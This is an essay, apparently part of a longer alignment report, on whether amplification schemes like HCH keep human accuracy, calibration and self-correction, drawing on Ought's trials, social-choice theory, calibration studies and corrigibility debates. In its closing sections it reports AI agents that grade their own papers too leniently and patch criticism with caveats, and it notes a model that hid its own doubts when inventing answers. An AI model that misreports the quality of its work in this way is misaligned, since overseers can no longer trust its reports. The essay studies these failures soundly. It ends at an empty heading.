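Even when a problem can be divided well, somebody in the tree has to find the division. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks that people are bad at this and that large organisations work poorly as a result. Some problems divide very well, as production lines and competitive markets show, but neat divisions are scarce, and he argues that anyone who could find them reliably would become rich. A plan to solve AI alignment by dividing it up would have to divide every subproblem in turn, and a single subproblem that people can't divide could ruin the plan.

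Wentworth adds that some judgments can't be delegated. A person who knows too little about a field to tell an expert from a confident fraud can't rely on somebody else to choose, because she would have to judge that person too. Information can also be lost when the question is put into words. A manager at a software company can explain the entire problem in reasonable detail, without dividing it, and the engineers may still build the wrong thing. If the person at the top of a tree leaves something important out of the question, no copy below can put it back.

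Dai was sceptical of HCH too, but he didn't think the failings of human organisations would carry over so directly. Copies of one person share the same goals, and in HCH their labour costs nothing. In economic theory, most of the waste in organisations comes from people having different interests. Wentworth replied that, in his experience of startups with about twenty people, coordination was hard even though nearly everyone wanted the company to succeed. He thought the difficulty was getting information to the right place.

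A third participant supported him with an example from early in the Covid pandemic. The members of his group house spent hours each week negotiating what everyone could do. Then they agreed that anyone could do anything, as long as they paid the house a dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of infection they took on. Although they trusted one another completely, the scheme saved them a lot of arguing, because each person could see from the price how much a risk mattered to the others. Dai replied that laborious negotiation is a smaller problem for a tree with unlimited free labour. Wentworth accepted that AI has one advantage over human organisations. When a single model plays every role, it is worth the designers' effort to work out an elaborate way of cooperating, because they have to teach it only once.

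Another defender of HCH said that the person at the top should pass a hard question on whole to many teams, some of which try to answer it while others criticise their work. Every copy should also have a pointer to the original request, to check when in doubt. A sensible research community might work this way, and it deals with the danger of one bad division at the top. But it protects against misunderstanding by letting copies read more of the context, so it suits high-bandwidth oversight much better than low-bandwidth oversight.

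Ought considered a related remedy, a command that turns the whole tree of questions and answers into data for other copies to examine. It would help when every copy has acted sensibly in its own small context but the overall answer is still wrong. But each copy examining the tree would see only a small part of it. Ought noted that reasoning about a large computation this way is probably hard for the same reasons that dividing any complex problem is hard, so the remedy may work only if the copies already reason well together.

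### Tasks that divide cleanly

The most successful trials used tasks where a subquestion carries everything needed to answer it. One of the five toy problems that Christiano and colleagues used in 2018 concerns a fixed way of shuffling 64 items, called σ. The model has to say where item x ends up after k shuffles. The hand-written algorithm that stood in for the human splits the question by the rule

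σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x))

The algorithm splits the question of where an item is after 32 shuffles into two questions, first where the item is after 16 and then where an item in that position would be after 16 more. The model can answer the second question without any information about the first or about what the answers are for. Errors still accumulated a little, and accuracy was slightly lower for questions one level up the tree than for those below, because each answer depended on several others. But splitting lost no knowledge, because the questions contained all the relevant facts and the algorithm had no tacit knowledge.

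The million-step Towers of Hanoi run had the same advantage. Neither experiment tested whether a system could work out a good way to split the task on its own, or whether it could succeed without knowledge that was missing from the messages.

Christiano and colleagues gave several reasons to expect that messier tasks could be divided too. A team of copies doesn't have to be efficient, because even if ten copies do only 10% better than one, their answers are still good enough to train an improved model. The copies can also work in sequence when a task can't be done in parallel, and they have no careers or office politics to manage. Human organisations lack these advantages and still often do far better than individuals.

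Christiano's team and Wentworth draw opposite conclusions from the same institutions. Organisations achieve things that no individual could, but their members often spend years learning their part of the work and the purpose it serves. A copy that lasts fifteen minutes can't do this, so the success of organisations is better evidence for trees whose members see and remember a lot than for trees of short-lived copies.

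### Programming in ten-minute turns

From September to November 2018, Ought tested the idea by having 103 volunteer programmers work in relay on problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people solve by writing code. Each player had ten minutes with a problem, then handed the notes and code to someone who had never seen them. A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem.

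The volunteers started 40 problems and solved four. They spent 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes a problem, which would often have been enough for one person working alone. But the work was spread unevenly, and only 25 of the problems passed through more than five people. The volunteers also had little practice at working in relays, and the organisers made no rigorous comparison with solo work. The organisers concluded only that relays of inexperienced volunteers are probably less efficient than solo work.

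The longest failed relay passed through 41 players and made real progress, but one line of the program was wrong. The mistake remained to the end because no player could find it in a ten-minute turn. One player recalled spending his whole turn reading a ten-page document of earlier attempts. He did his best work when the previous player had left a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, which he could do without understanding the rest.

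Ought measured capability, meaning whether a relay reached the right answer, and not whether the players kept their usual standards of care. The faulty line suggests that they may have found those standards hard to keep. A player with ten minutes has to choose between checking earlier work and doing any of her own, whereas a programmer with a free afternoon has time to test old code before adding to it. A relay also differs from a tree because the players shared the same notes and could in principle read all of them.

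### Judging an argument one step at a time

A later trial came closer to testing judgment. Ought (2020) asked whether people who each see only one step of an argument can together tell whether its conclusion is true. An expert read a film review and wrote a claim about it that they had to be at least 90% sure was true or at least 90% sure was false. The expert then made the best case for the claim, using subclaims supported by short quotations. A second expert who had also read the review added quotations that undermined the case. Judges who had not read the review each saw a single step and estimated how likely it was to hold. At least four judges assessed each step, and the group accepted the claim only if every step passed.

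Ought compared full arguments with two simpler versions. Judges saw only the claim at depth 0, and the claim with quotations for and against it at depth 1. At depth 2, the full argument, they also assessed the subclaims. The analysis covered 49 arguments and 2,722 judgments.

| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | Accepted claims that were true | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only (depth 0) | 8% | 100% | 55% |
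| Claim and quotations (depth 1) | 36% | 82% | 65% |
| Claim, subclaims and quotations (depth 2) | 42% | 91% | 69% |

About half of the claims were false, so rejecting every claim would have been right 51% of the time. Judges who read arguments did better than that, and the steps they thought weakest were more often in arguments for false claims. But as a group they still rejected more than half of the true claims, partly because every step had to pass. If judges recognise a sound step 90% of the time, they will accept an argument with four sound steps only 66% of the time.

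The figures in the table also make the method look better than it is. The judges disagreed widely, so Ought had to choose how to combine their estimates, and it chose the rule for each depth after seeing the results. The rule for depth 2 took roughly the lowest estimate any judge gave for a step and rejected the step if that estimate was below 23%. Under three other rules, accuracy at depth 2 ranged from 55% to 67%. The gap between depth 1 and depth 2 is too small to show that longer arguments helped.

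Ought then examined the mistakes under one of these rules, which accepted nine false claims and rejected twelve true ones. Some of the false claims show how a fragment can mislead. One was that a film is about a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations described the activists as "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which could describe teenagers. Anyone who had read the review would know that Ebert was mocking immature adults, one of whom had finished college. But the evidence for this was scattered across perhaps 5,000 characters, and the second expert couldn't find a 200-character quotation that made it clear.

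In eight of the nine cases, the judges failed to notice that a piece of evidence was missing. One claim was that Ebert was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film made political statements, that it criticised Chinese communism, and that Ebert was excited to see it spread, but not that he was excited about the politics. He was in fact excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert knew this but could reply only with quotations, and there was no passage to quote that would show the evidence was missing.

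True claims failed for a similar reason when the evidence lay in the overall effect of a passage. One reviewer conveys approval of a film by describing its heroine's small humiliations, scene after scene. Each sentence alone reveals little about the film's quality, but the paragraph as a whole is clearly favourable. The evidence was similarly indirect or ambiguous in six of the twelve rejected cases. Mistakes by the experts who built the arguments contributed to eight of the twelve, so splitting was not the only cause.

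These were short reviews in plain English, and the judges could presumably have settled many of the claims by reading them. Unlike the 2018 experiments, the trial therefore measured how well ordinary good judgment works when each judge sees only a small part of the text. The loss was considerable, but the arguments were also very small, at about four steps each. Ought expected larger arguments to do better, and proposed letting the second expert reply in their own words as well as in quotations, which would have let them point out the missing evidence about China. Judges would then have to decide whether to believe an expert's account of a review that only the experts had read.

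## Consistency and calibration of the combined system

The judges' accuracy in Ought's film-review trial depended partly on the rule for combining their judgments. A bad rule can lower accuracy or, worse, make a group contradict itself even when every member is consistent.

### Three judges and a contract

List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, discuss a court of three judges who have to decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. The law makes the defendant liable only if there was a valid contract (p) and the defendant did something that such a contract forbids (q).

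| | p: valid contract | q: breach | p and q: liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge is consistent. Judge 1, for example, finds no breach and therefore no liability. But the majority accepts p, accepts q and rejects "p and q". Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. The defendant is liable if the court votes on p and q and then draws the conclusion, but not if it votes only on liability.

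In a starker example, three workers consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Two think the danger is serious, two think the device would work, and two think they can bear the loss of pay. But each worker doubts a different one of these claims, so all three vote against buying it.

List and Pettit proved that the problem isn't peculiar to majority voting. They consider a group of two or more people who judge at least p, q, "p and q", and the denial of "p and q". Each person's judgments are complete (the person accepts either a proposition or its denial), consistent, and deductively closed, which means that the person accepts whatever follows from the rest. No rule for combining such judgments can guarantee that the group's judgments will also be complete, consistent and deductively closed if the rule meets these conditions:

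- **Universal domain:** the rule works for every possible combination of rational individual judgments.
- **Anonymity:** the result stays the same if members swap their sets of judgments with each other.
- **Systematicity:** the group's verdict on a proposition depends only on the members' verdicts on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

Anonymity and systematicity together mean that the court's verdict on a proposition can depend only on how many of the three judges vote yes. The propositions p, q and "not both p and q" each get two yes votes, so the court has to accept all three or reject all three. If it accepts them, it contradicts itself. If it rejects them, completeness requires it to accept "p and q", which implies p, but it has rejected p.

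A group can rule out contradictions only by giving something up. It can let one member decide, or accept a proposition only when a very large majority supports it. With k connected propositions, a majority of more than (k − 1)/k is enough to prevent contradictions. All three judges on the court would have to agree, and a group judging 100 connected propositions would need a majority of more than 99%. List and Pettit expect that most groups with such a rule would leave too many questions undecided to get anything done.

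The natural way for a tree to avoid inconsistency is to settle the premises first and deduce the conclusion from them. A copy at the top asks whether the contract was valid and whether the defendant broke it, gets a yes to both, and concludes that the defendant is liable. This conclusion is consistent with the answers below it, but it depends on how the copy split the question. If the copy had asked several others directly about liability, most might have said no. List and Pettit add that people can disagree about which propositions are the premises. A judge who is sure that the defendant isn't liable might treat that as a reason to doubt that the contract was valid.

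### When copies of one person fall into the trap

List and Pettit wrote about courts, committees and political parties, so applying their theorem to HCH is an inference. The dilemma arises only when members disagree, and copies of one person who see the same evidence in the same words will mostly agree. Their majority view is then the person's own view, which is consistent if the person is consistent.

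Copies that see different evidence can reproduce the court's table exactly. For example, one copy might read a letter suggesting the defendant kept to the terms, a second might read a memo suggesting nobody signed the contract, and a third might read neither. A tree creates such differences by design, because it divides long material among its copies.

Some disagreements don't make the majority's judgments inconsistent. List and Pettit describe a theorem of List's for groups with an odd number of members. If the members can stand in a line so that, for every proposition, those who accept it are all on one side and those who reject it are all on the other, the majority is consistent. The person in the middle then agrees with the majority about everything. Copies that differ only in strictness can form such a line, from the most lenient to the strictest, but copies that have read different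 documents often can't.

Even identical copies can contradict one another if they answer separately. Suppose every copy is 70% sure of p and 70% sure of q, treats the two as independent, and says yes to anything more likely than not. A copy asked whether p is true says yes, and so does a copy asked whether q is true. A copy asked whether both are true calculates a probability of 49% and says no. A person who saw the three questions together would notice the conflict, but no copy in the tree does.

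Copies can avoid this by reporting probabilities and averaging them. If the judges are certain of their verdicts, the averages are 2/3 for a valid contract, 2/3 for a breach and 1/3 for liability. These are compatible, because an average of coherent probabilities is always coherent. List and Pettit's theorem doesn't apply because it covers only acceptance and rejection, not degrees of confidence.

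### From confidence in the parts to confidence in the whole

Coherent probabilities can be badly calibrated, even when they come from well-calibrated copies. Suppose two copies start out 50% sure that a contract is enforceable, and each then reads a letter that makes it 80% sure. If the letters are independent evidence, the right combined figure is about 94%, because each letter multiplies the odds by four. If both copies read the same letter, the right figure is still 80%. A copy above them that receives only "80%" twice can't tell which figure to report, and averaging gives 80% in both cases.

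The business owner's problem from earlier has the same structure. Suppose a contract has ten clauses, each with a 95% chance of standing up in court. If the clauses fail independently, the chance that all ten stand is about 60%. If they stand or fall together, it is 95%, and if no two can fail at once, it is 50%. The copy assigned to each clause is perfectly calibrated in all three cases. The tree can give a well-calibrated answer about the whole contract only if some copy knows how the clauses' failures are related, and that information is easily lost when each copy sees only one clause.

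### Good methods that fail in company

The independence thesis holds, more generally, that rational individuals can form irrational groups and that irrational individuals can form rational ones. Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks (2011) examined it in *The Independence Thesis* with a mathematical model of science. In the model, each scientist repeatedly chooses a theory to work on, then sees how useful her result is and what results her colleagues got. Her method is good if the probability that she is working on the best theory approaches 1 over time.

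In one of their cases, a psychologist studies how people represent concepts. At step n she picks a theory at random with probability about 1/n, and otherwise works on whichever theory has done best so far. Working alone, she succeeds, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit and so she never stops returning to neglected theories.

Suppose that she explores less when she sees more of other people's evidence, which sounds reasonable. Alone, she behaves as before. With one colleague who works at the same pace, she lowers the probability of a random choice to 1/n². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never reaches 2, so on average she will make fewer than two random choices, however long her career lasts. If the best theory does badly at first through bad luck, she and her colleague may both abandon it for good. A careful person in a tree might make a similar mistake by checking less because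 she knows thousands of copies are also checking.

Unreliable individuals can also form a reliable group. Mayo-Wilson and colleagues describe scientists who each have a favourite theory and otherwise follow the best results so far. None is reliable alone, but a community in which every theory has a supporter will find the best one. Copies of a single person would all have the same favourite unless their instructions gave them different ones. In *The Independence Thesis in Practice*, Rich and Liu (2024) doubt that real cases of rational groups with irrational members are as common as such models suggest. Their doubts don't extend to good individuals who form a bad group, the half of the thesis that implies an amplified system could lose the good epistemic properties of the humans it imitates.

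One theorem supports inheritance in this model. Some methods find the best theory whatever the scientist's colleagues do, and a group in which everyone uses such methods is always reliable. It isn't enough for each method to work well when a scientist uses it alone. These results describe what happens after unlimited time, however, so a copy that lasts a day could use an excellent method and still stop far too early.

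### Preferences that appear only in groups

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) tested real language models for a gap between individual and group behaviour. They had 24 copies of one model play a naming game. In each turn, two randomly selected copies each chose a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. A copy could see its own last five turns but had no information that it belonged to a population. The researchers ran the game between 20 and 40 times with each of four models.

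The copies always ended up agreeing on one letter. This took about 15 rounds with three of the models and longer with Llama 2, the oldest. The letters were equally useful and appeared in a random order each time, so each should have won about equally often, but some won much more often than others. Yet neither Claude 3.5 Sonnet nor Llama 2 showed a statistically significant preference among the ten letters when making a first choice, with no earlier turns to consider.

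The researchers traced the source using a list of two letters, Q and M. On its first move, Llama 3.1 chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, not significantly different from half. It chose M about 48.7% of the time on its second move and 56.3% on its third. From then on, copies increasingly met others that were already playing M, and the population tended to settle on it.

The change came from how copies responded to failure. A copy that had played M and then Q, and had failed to match both times, chose M next in 84.8% of cases. A copy with the mirror-image history, Q and then M, chose Q next in 45.1%. Each copy therefore had a bias that appeared only after certain experiences, so a test of first moves could not have revealed it. Developers could look for such biases in a single model by giving it pairs of mirror-image histories and comparing its choices. This would take less computation than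 running whole populations, but they would have to guess which histories matter.

The group's preference was so strong in Llama 3.1 that the population drifted to M on its own, even when the researchers started every copy with a memory of only Q. In other models, a new letter replaced the old one only if some copies kept playing it no matter what the others played, and the share of such copies needed ranged from 2% to 67%.

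If first moves measure an individual's even-handedness, this result is a counterexample to the claim that groups inherit even-handedness from their members. It is weaker evidence about accuracy, because neither letter was correct. The game also rewarded agreement, whereas a copy in HCH just answers its question. The result is more relevant to teams of AI agents that talk repeatedly and have to agree on a plan, and to any version of amplification in which copies negotiate.

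### Trusting what one will believe later

People who notice a contradiction in their beliefs usually think more and expect their beliefs to improve. Logical induction is a mathematical theory of when that expectation makes sense. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to statements, such as unproved conjectures, and revises them over time. It works like a betting market in which traders with different strategies for answering questions bet against each other, successful traders gain influence, and the prices serve as the inductor's probabilities. The prices must be such that no trader with limited computing power can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

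A logical inductor provably trusts its later beliefs more than its present ones. Roughly, if it were given the information today that it will assign a conjecture a probability of at least 90% next month, it would assign at least about 90% now. HCH has no such theorem. Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, compared the two by treating HCH as a model of computation. *Epistemology of HCH* reports his view that there is no reason to expect HCH to meet the rationality guarantees of logical induction by default.

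Demski compares the whole of HCH to a logical inductor at a single moment. HCH consists of copies of one person at one point in time, and that person never learns a better way of answering questions, however many copies there are. A person who consults HCH is just HCH again, so there is no later, wiser version to trust. One could instead compare trees of increasing depth, but nobody has proved that a person should trust an eleven-level tree more than a ten-level one.

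Demski wondered whether HCH could have something like self-trust if humans who deliberate eventually notice and correct every Dutch book that an efficient computation can find. A Dutch book is a set of bets that a reasoner considers fair but that together guarantee a loss. Suppose that one copy gives an 80% chance that a contract is enforceable, and another, asked whether it is unenforceable, says 40%. Someone could sell the tree a bet on each outcome for a total of €1.20, and the tree would get back only €1 because only one bet would pay out. Demski's assumption might supply the missing theorem, but he offered the idea as an interesting possibility and didn't prove it.

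The assumption is demanding because copies may contradict each other without ever seeing each other's answers. The tree in the house example produces 120,000 reports, which form about 7 billion pairs. Checking every pair would still miss contradictions like the court's, since any two of its three verdicts are compatible. There are about 290 trillion groups of three. No copy could search them all, so the person would need a strategy for finding the groups that matter, and a careful person's habit of fixing contradictions when she sees them is not such a strategy.

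Christiano replied that the two main ways to improve predictions are deliberation, which HCH relies on, and trial and error, which logical inductors rely on. Trial and error works eventually, but it may optimise something nobody wants, and strategies with aims of their own can gain influence and do harm a limited number of times before the guarantee takes effect. Nobody knows whether deliberation works, but the original person's preferences can guide it, and a strong enough deliberator might keep such strategies in check.

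Demski thought it was hard to separate deliberation from trial and error. Weighing several hypotheses by how well they predict the evidence looks like trial and error, yet any sensible deliberator does it. He also distinguished the logical induction algorithm, which tries out many strategies, from the criterion it satisfies, which is a standard for how anyone's beliefs should change with thought. One could hold HCH to that standard without building a market like the algorithm's. But the algorithm learns from feedback on some of its answers, and nobody can give timely feedback on a question that would take ten years to settle.

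### Whether longer reasoning improves calibration

Giving one model more time to reason is the simplest kind of amplification, and researchers can directly measure its effect on calibration. Studies from 2025 and 2026 seem to disagree about this effect. Most of them measure expected calibration error. To compute it, researchers group answers by the model's stated confidence, compare each group's average confidence with its share of correct answers, and average the gaps, weighted by group size.

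*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim et al., 2025) found that more reasoning improves calibration. It compared six models that reason at length with similar models that don't, on six sets of questions, and the reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of the 36 comparisons. On trivia questions, for example, one reasoning model had a calibration error of 4.2 percentage points, while its counterpart had an error of 12.9 with nearly the same accuracy. The count of 33 may be slightly too high, because the published results for two of the six models are identical to the third decimal place, which suggests a copying error.

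Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Reasoning about Uncertainty* by varying how much the same models reasoned. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini became better calibrated when extra reasoning made them more accurate. On hard science questions, accuracy rose by 10.8% and calibration error fell by 5.5%. On obscure factual questions, accuracy barely rose and calibration got worse. On questions the models got wrong at every level of effort, more reasoning made them more confident, and calibration error rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude.

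Part of the conflict comes from how calibration is measured. Suppose a model assigns 90% confidence to every answer. If extra reasoning raises its accuracy from 60% to 80%, its calibration error falls from 30 points to 10, even though its confidence still doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If the reasoning raises its stated confidence but not its accuracy, the error grows. Mei and colleagues found this pattern in most of the models they tested, with calibration closely following accuracy.

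But greater accuracy can't explain all the calibration gains that Yoon and colleagues found. One reasoning model was 7 points less accurate than its counterpart on a set of factual questions but still better calibrated. When the researchers removed the parts of one model's written reasoning where it considered alternatives or backtracked, its calibration error on trivia rose from 4.2 to 16.1 points, slightly worse than with no reasoning. Forcing models to reason for longer by adding the word "Wait" didn't reliably improve calibration. The two studies therefore agree more than they appear to. Reasoning improves calibration when the model uses it to test its answer, and making the reasoning longer doesn't make the model do that.

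Other studies seem to conflict because they measure different things. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) reported that Gemini 2.5 Flash became more overconfident as its thinking budget grew. But the task was to predict how much confidence climate scientists had assigned to statements in official reports. A model can predict this badly and still be well calibrated about its own answers. In the same study, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 48.7% to 89.3% when it could search for evidence. Some of that gain may come from finding the reports themselves, which print the confidence labels.

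*Thinking Out Loud* (2025) found that a model's accuracy and stated confidence were both lower when its reasoning was longer, most clearly in DeepSeek-R1. Hard questions probably cause both the extra length and the mistakes, so this comparison can't show how reasoning longer about the same question would affect accuracy or confidence.

*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) argues that calibration first improves with reasoning and then gets worse as a model locks in its first guess, but the study is very weak evidence for this drift. It used 47 trick questions and compared reasoning budgets in only one small model. That model's calibration error fell from 10.4 points with light reasoning to 1.5 with heavy reasoning, the opposite of what the theory predicts. The paper also reports that average confidence exceeded accuracy by more than 25 points at every budget, which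 contradicts those figures because this gap can't be larger than the calibration error.

Researchers can also measure a model's uncertainty from the probabilities it assigns to possible answers instead of from its stated confidence. Longer reasoning clearly makes this measure less reliable. *When Thinking Hurts* (2026) compared two versions of a small model that answers questions about images. The spread of these probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with a score of 0.899 in the version without long reasoning and 0.492 in the reasoning version, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The spread of probabilities during the reasoning still scored 0.786, so the uncertainty hadn't disappeared.

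*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) gives a likely explanation. As a model reasons, it moves towards a conclusion, and by the time it writes the answer, its preceding text makes that answer very probable, right or wrong. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) raises a similar concern that reasoning models may have largely settled on an answer before researchers measure its probability. A high probability would then be weak evidence that the answer is correct.

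*CALIBER* (2026) treats a model's confidence before reasoning as an estimate of whether it can solve the problem, and its confidence after reasoning as an estimate of whether its particular answer is right. A copy in the tree could use the first to decide which questions to split further and the second to decide how far to rely on a reply. A tree that used one in place of the other could be badly calibrated even if both estimates were good.

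How developers train a model to reason matters too. *TRAPSBench*, a 2026 test that includes unanswerable questions about videos, found that reasoning made one model 4 to 13 percentage points better at declining to answer, but made a Qwen model worse. *TRAPSBench* also found that in 24% of the sampled cases where the Qwen model invented an answer, its reasoning contained doubts that the answer left out. If copies in a tree pass up only their answers, the copy that combines those answers doesn't receive such doubts.

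Passing the reasoning up along with the answer would preserve the doubts, but the copy that receives it has to use it well. Mei and colleagues tested this step by giving a model's reasoning to a fresh copy of the same model and asking how likely the original answer was to be right. This improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, especially when the instructions told the fresh copy to look for flaws. With neutral instructions, average calibration got slightly worse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, initially the best calibrated of the models, became more overconfident after reading its own reasoning, and the share of its answers given 90% to 95% confidence nearly doubled.

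## Self-correction and resistance to misleading arguments

Claude became more overconfident when it reread its own reasoning, but rereading is also how careful people find their mistakes. Accuracy and calibration can fade over many rounds of amplification because neither restores itself. A habit of looking for one's own mistakes might last longer, since anyone who has it can notice it weakening and work on it. This is the strongest argument for the inheritance principle. If this argument holds, the human only has to be good enough at the start, and later rounds can be imperfect.

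### A habit that maintains itself

In *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, Zhu describes people he calls "epistemically corrigible". They care deeply about the truth and about getting better at finding it. They know they have biases and blind spots, look for ways to remove them, and take even strange ideas seriously. Over time, their beliefs become truer and they get better at forming them. Given long enough, such people tend to converge on the correct conclusions.

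Zhu offers these people as an analogy for a corrigible AI, which tries to help its operator the way they try to find the truth. He reports Christiano's intuitions that corrigibility has a simple core that people should be able to teach to a powerful AI, and that a somewhat corrigible agent will want to become more so. Christiano reasons that an agent with only a rough idea of its overseer's preferences still knows that the overseer would want it to have a better one. When it helps build another agent, it will therefore try to give that agent a better understanding than its own. Zhu adds that caution is self-reinforcing, because an agent that worries about going wrong wants to learn more ways in which things go wrong.

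The same reasoning applies to beliefs. Suppose a contract reviewer knows that she is too easily impressed by a confident tone. She would like an assistant that is less impressed by it, and an assistant that shared her desire to correct this bias would want its own successor to do better still. For these improvements to continue, the desire must be simple enough for a model to learn from examples, and the reviewer and the first model must already have enough of it. Each reasoner must also succeed in making the improvements it wants, which is harder than wanting them. For example, the reviewer can ask for an assistant without her bias, but she marks its work, and her marks will favour a confident tone.

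### Whether a model can learn the attitude

Yudkowsky agreed that corrigibility probably has a core simpler than human values as a whole. He doubted that training on human-labelled examples would find it, because almost any detailed way of thinking leads a capable agent to act on its own conclusions instead of deferring to someone else's. He compared a deferential superintelligence to one that permanently believes 51 is a prime number. Such a mind is possible, but it would have to keep improving in every other way without ever learning from the losses this belief caused.

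That objection has much less force against epistemic corrigibility, and may even support it. Yudkowsky also imagined someone who had learned in childhood to defer to the Bible about what is true. If that person's intelligence kept rising, he expected their way of forming beliefs to "explode" at some point. If he is right, rising intelligence would tend to undo mistakes as well as deference. But it pushes reasoners towards the truth only where their mistakes have consequences they can detect. Someone who thinks 51 is prime will keep getting sums wrong, while someone with a mistaken theory of justice may never run into anything that contradicts it.

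Another of Yudkowsky's objections applies to good epistemic habits as much as to corrigibility. He argued that when developers train a model to do X, they get a model that mostly does X but has "weird squiggles", meaning strange exceptions on inputs that look ordinary. A model might admit its mistakes on nearly every subject but stubbornly defend them on a few, without anyone knowing which. If it then helped judge its successor, it could pass these exceptions on.

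Christiano replied that the method doesn't have to work on the first attempt. Developers can experiment on small systems whose failures do little harm, and some methods keep working at larger scales once people have got them right. A good cryptography library, for example, can protect messages against faster computers by using longer keys. He put the chance that alignment is a problem of this kind at more than one in three, and understood Yudkowsky to put it below one in ten. Good epistemic habits may be easier to test on small systems than good intentions, because developers can plant an error in a model's work and see whether the model finds and fixes it.

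Yudkowsky also doubted that people can recognise good reasoning by checking it step by step. He said that much of human intelligence never becomes verbal, and that a person who could discuss Go but couldn't learn from playing it would lack something essential. People correct many of their mistakes by doing something badly and gradually getting a feel for what went wrong. A tree whose copies examine only one another's written steps could lose that kind of correction.

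### Whether there is a threshold

Zhu suggests that an agent above some threshold of corrigibility will keep becoming more cautious about whether it is really helping. A simple calculation shows how a threshold for self-correction could arise. Suppose a copy of the system judges a criticism of its own reasoning correctly with probability x. Three copies vote on each criticism, and the next model learns the majority's verdicts perfectly. If the copies make independent mistakes, then

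xₙ₊₁ = 3xₙ² − 2xₙ³

The threshold is 0.5. If x starts at 0.6, it rises to about 0.97 in five rounds, and if it starts at 0.4, it falls to about 0.03. A small advantage at the start is enough for x to end up near 1 instead of near 0, which is what supporters of the self-reinforcement argument need.

But the same person may have a different x for different subjects. The contract reviewer might judge criticism of her arithmetic correctly nine times in ten and criticism of her politics only four times in ten. Repeated rounds would then make the system nearly perfect at arithmetic and almost incapable of revising its political views. Real copies also share blind spots, so even above the threshold, voting would correct fewer errors than the formula predicts.

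Zhu's epistemically corrigible people improve over time, but Demski pointed out that the person in HCH doesn't. Any improvement therefore has to come through training. Some copy must notice a bad habit and describe it, and the engineers must train the next model to avoid it. The human at the top of the team stays the same, so her old biases re-enter the training data in every round unless her assistants warn her in time.

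Christiano treats the self-reinforcement claim as uncertain. According to *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, he accepts that corrigibility may be neither safely learnable nor robust, and he would be far more pessimistic about his whole approach if that were true. He told Dai that he had become less convinced that corrigibility is the right idea for reasoning about what happens inside an amplified system, though he still thought it suited the system's outward behaviour. His doubt about the inside of the system matters for self-correction because, if habits of self-correction survive amplification, they have to survive there.

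### Self-correction in current models

AI agents now spend days producing and revising research, so people can observe whether they correct themselves. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test based on two unpublished AI papers. For each one, researchers gave agents its main question, computing power and six days to write their own paper. The people who wrote the original papers reviewed the results. According to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*, the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, with a separate run on GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra as a check. The reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

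The agents reviewed their own drafts many times and found many of the faults that the experts later raised. Over ten rounds of revision on one paper, the agent's own reviewer never recommended acceptance. But it was still too lenient, usually giving a "weak reject" to work that the experts rejected outright. When different reviewing tools disagreed, the agents gave too much weight to the most lenient one.

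Finding the faults did surprisingly little to improve the work. AI as Normal Technology reports that the agents responded to criticism by adding caveats to their findings and continuing in the same direction. They dropped their most ambitious aims within the first day, sometimes based on poor or artificial data, and never fundamentally changed their approach after that. A lack of resources doesn't explain this, since both runs ended with more than half the money unspent and one agent declared itself finished seven hours early.

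Noticing a mistake and repairing it are therefore different abilities, and Zhu's epistemically corrigible person needs both. A caveat makes a paper more honest, and a tree that passed such caveats upwards would be better calibrated than one that dropped them, but a caveat doesn't fix the faulty experiment. The evidence comes from only two papers. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question, and one reviewer was also an author of the study.

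Newer models share some of the weakness. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on everyday tasks from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. None met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. On research tasks, the models relied on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better work by people. Lack of general ability only partly explains this. When people graded the work by hand, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. A month earlier, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, had reported 65% for the best models of the time, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. If the two rounds are comparable, the best score rose quickly while the reliance on first attempts remained.

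A preference for one's own output is especially harmful in a tree of copies. A copy that compares several answers is usually comparing the work of other copies, perhaps with one answer from a person. If it favours answers that read like its own writing, it will tend to discard the one most likely to contain a correction.

More rounds of checking don't reliably help either. IBM's *Researchers gave AI models some colored pencils to copy the Mona Lisa* (2026) describes a small test by a start-up, TryAI, in which four models drew pictures and could stop at any time to inspect and revise them. In all eight runs that the researchers scored, the finished drawing was worse than an earlier version, which the model could have kept. Gemini 3.6 Flash inspected its Mona Lisa 22 times and did best at about the fifth. But if the scores had merely varied at random around a constant level, the last of the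 22 would still have fallen below the best one 21 times out of 22. The result is therefore good evidence that later inspections brought no steady improvement, but weak evidence that they made the drawings worse.

### Inputs that defeat good judgment

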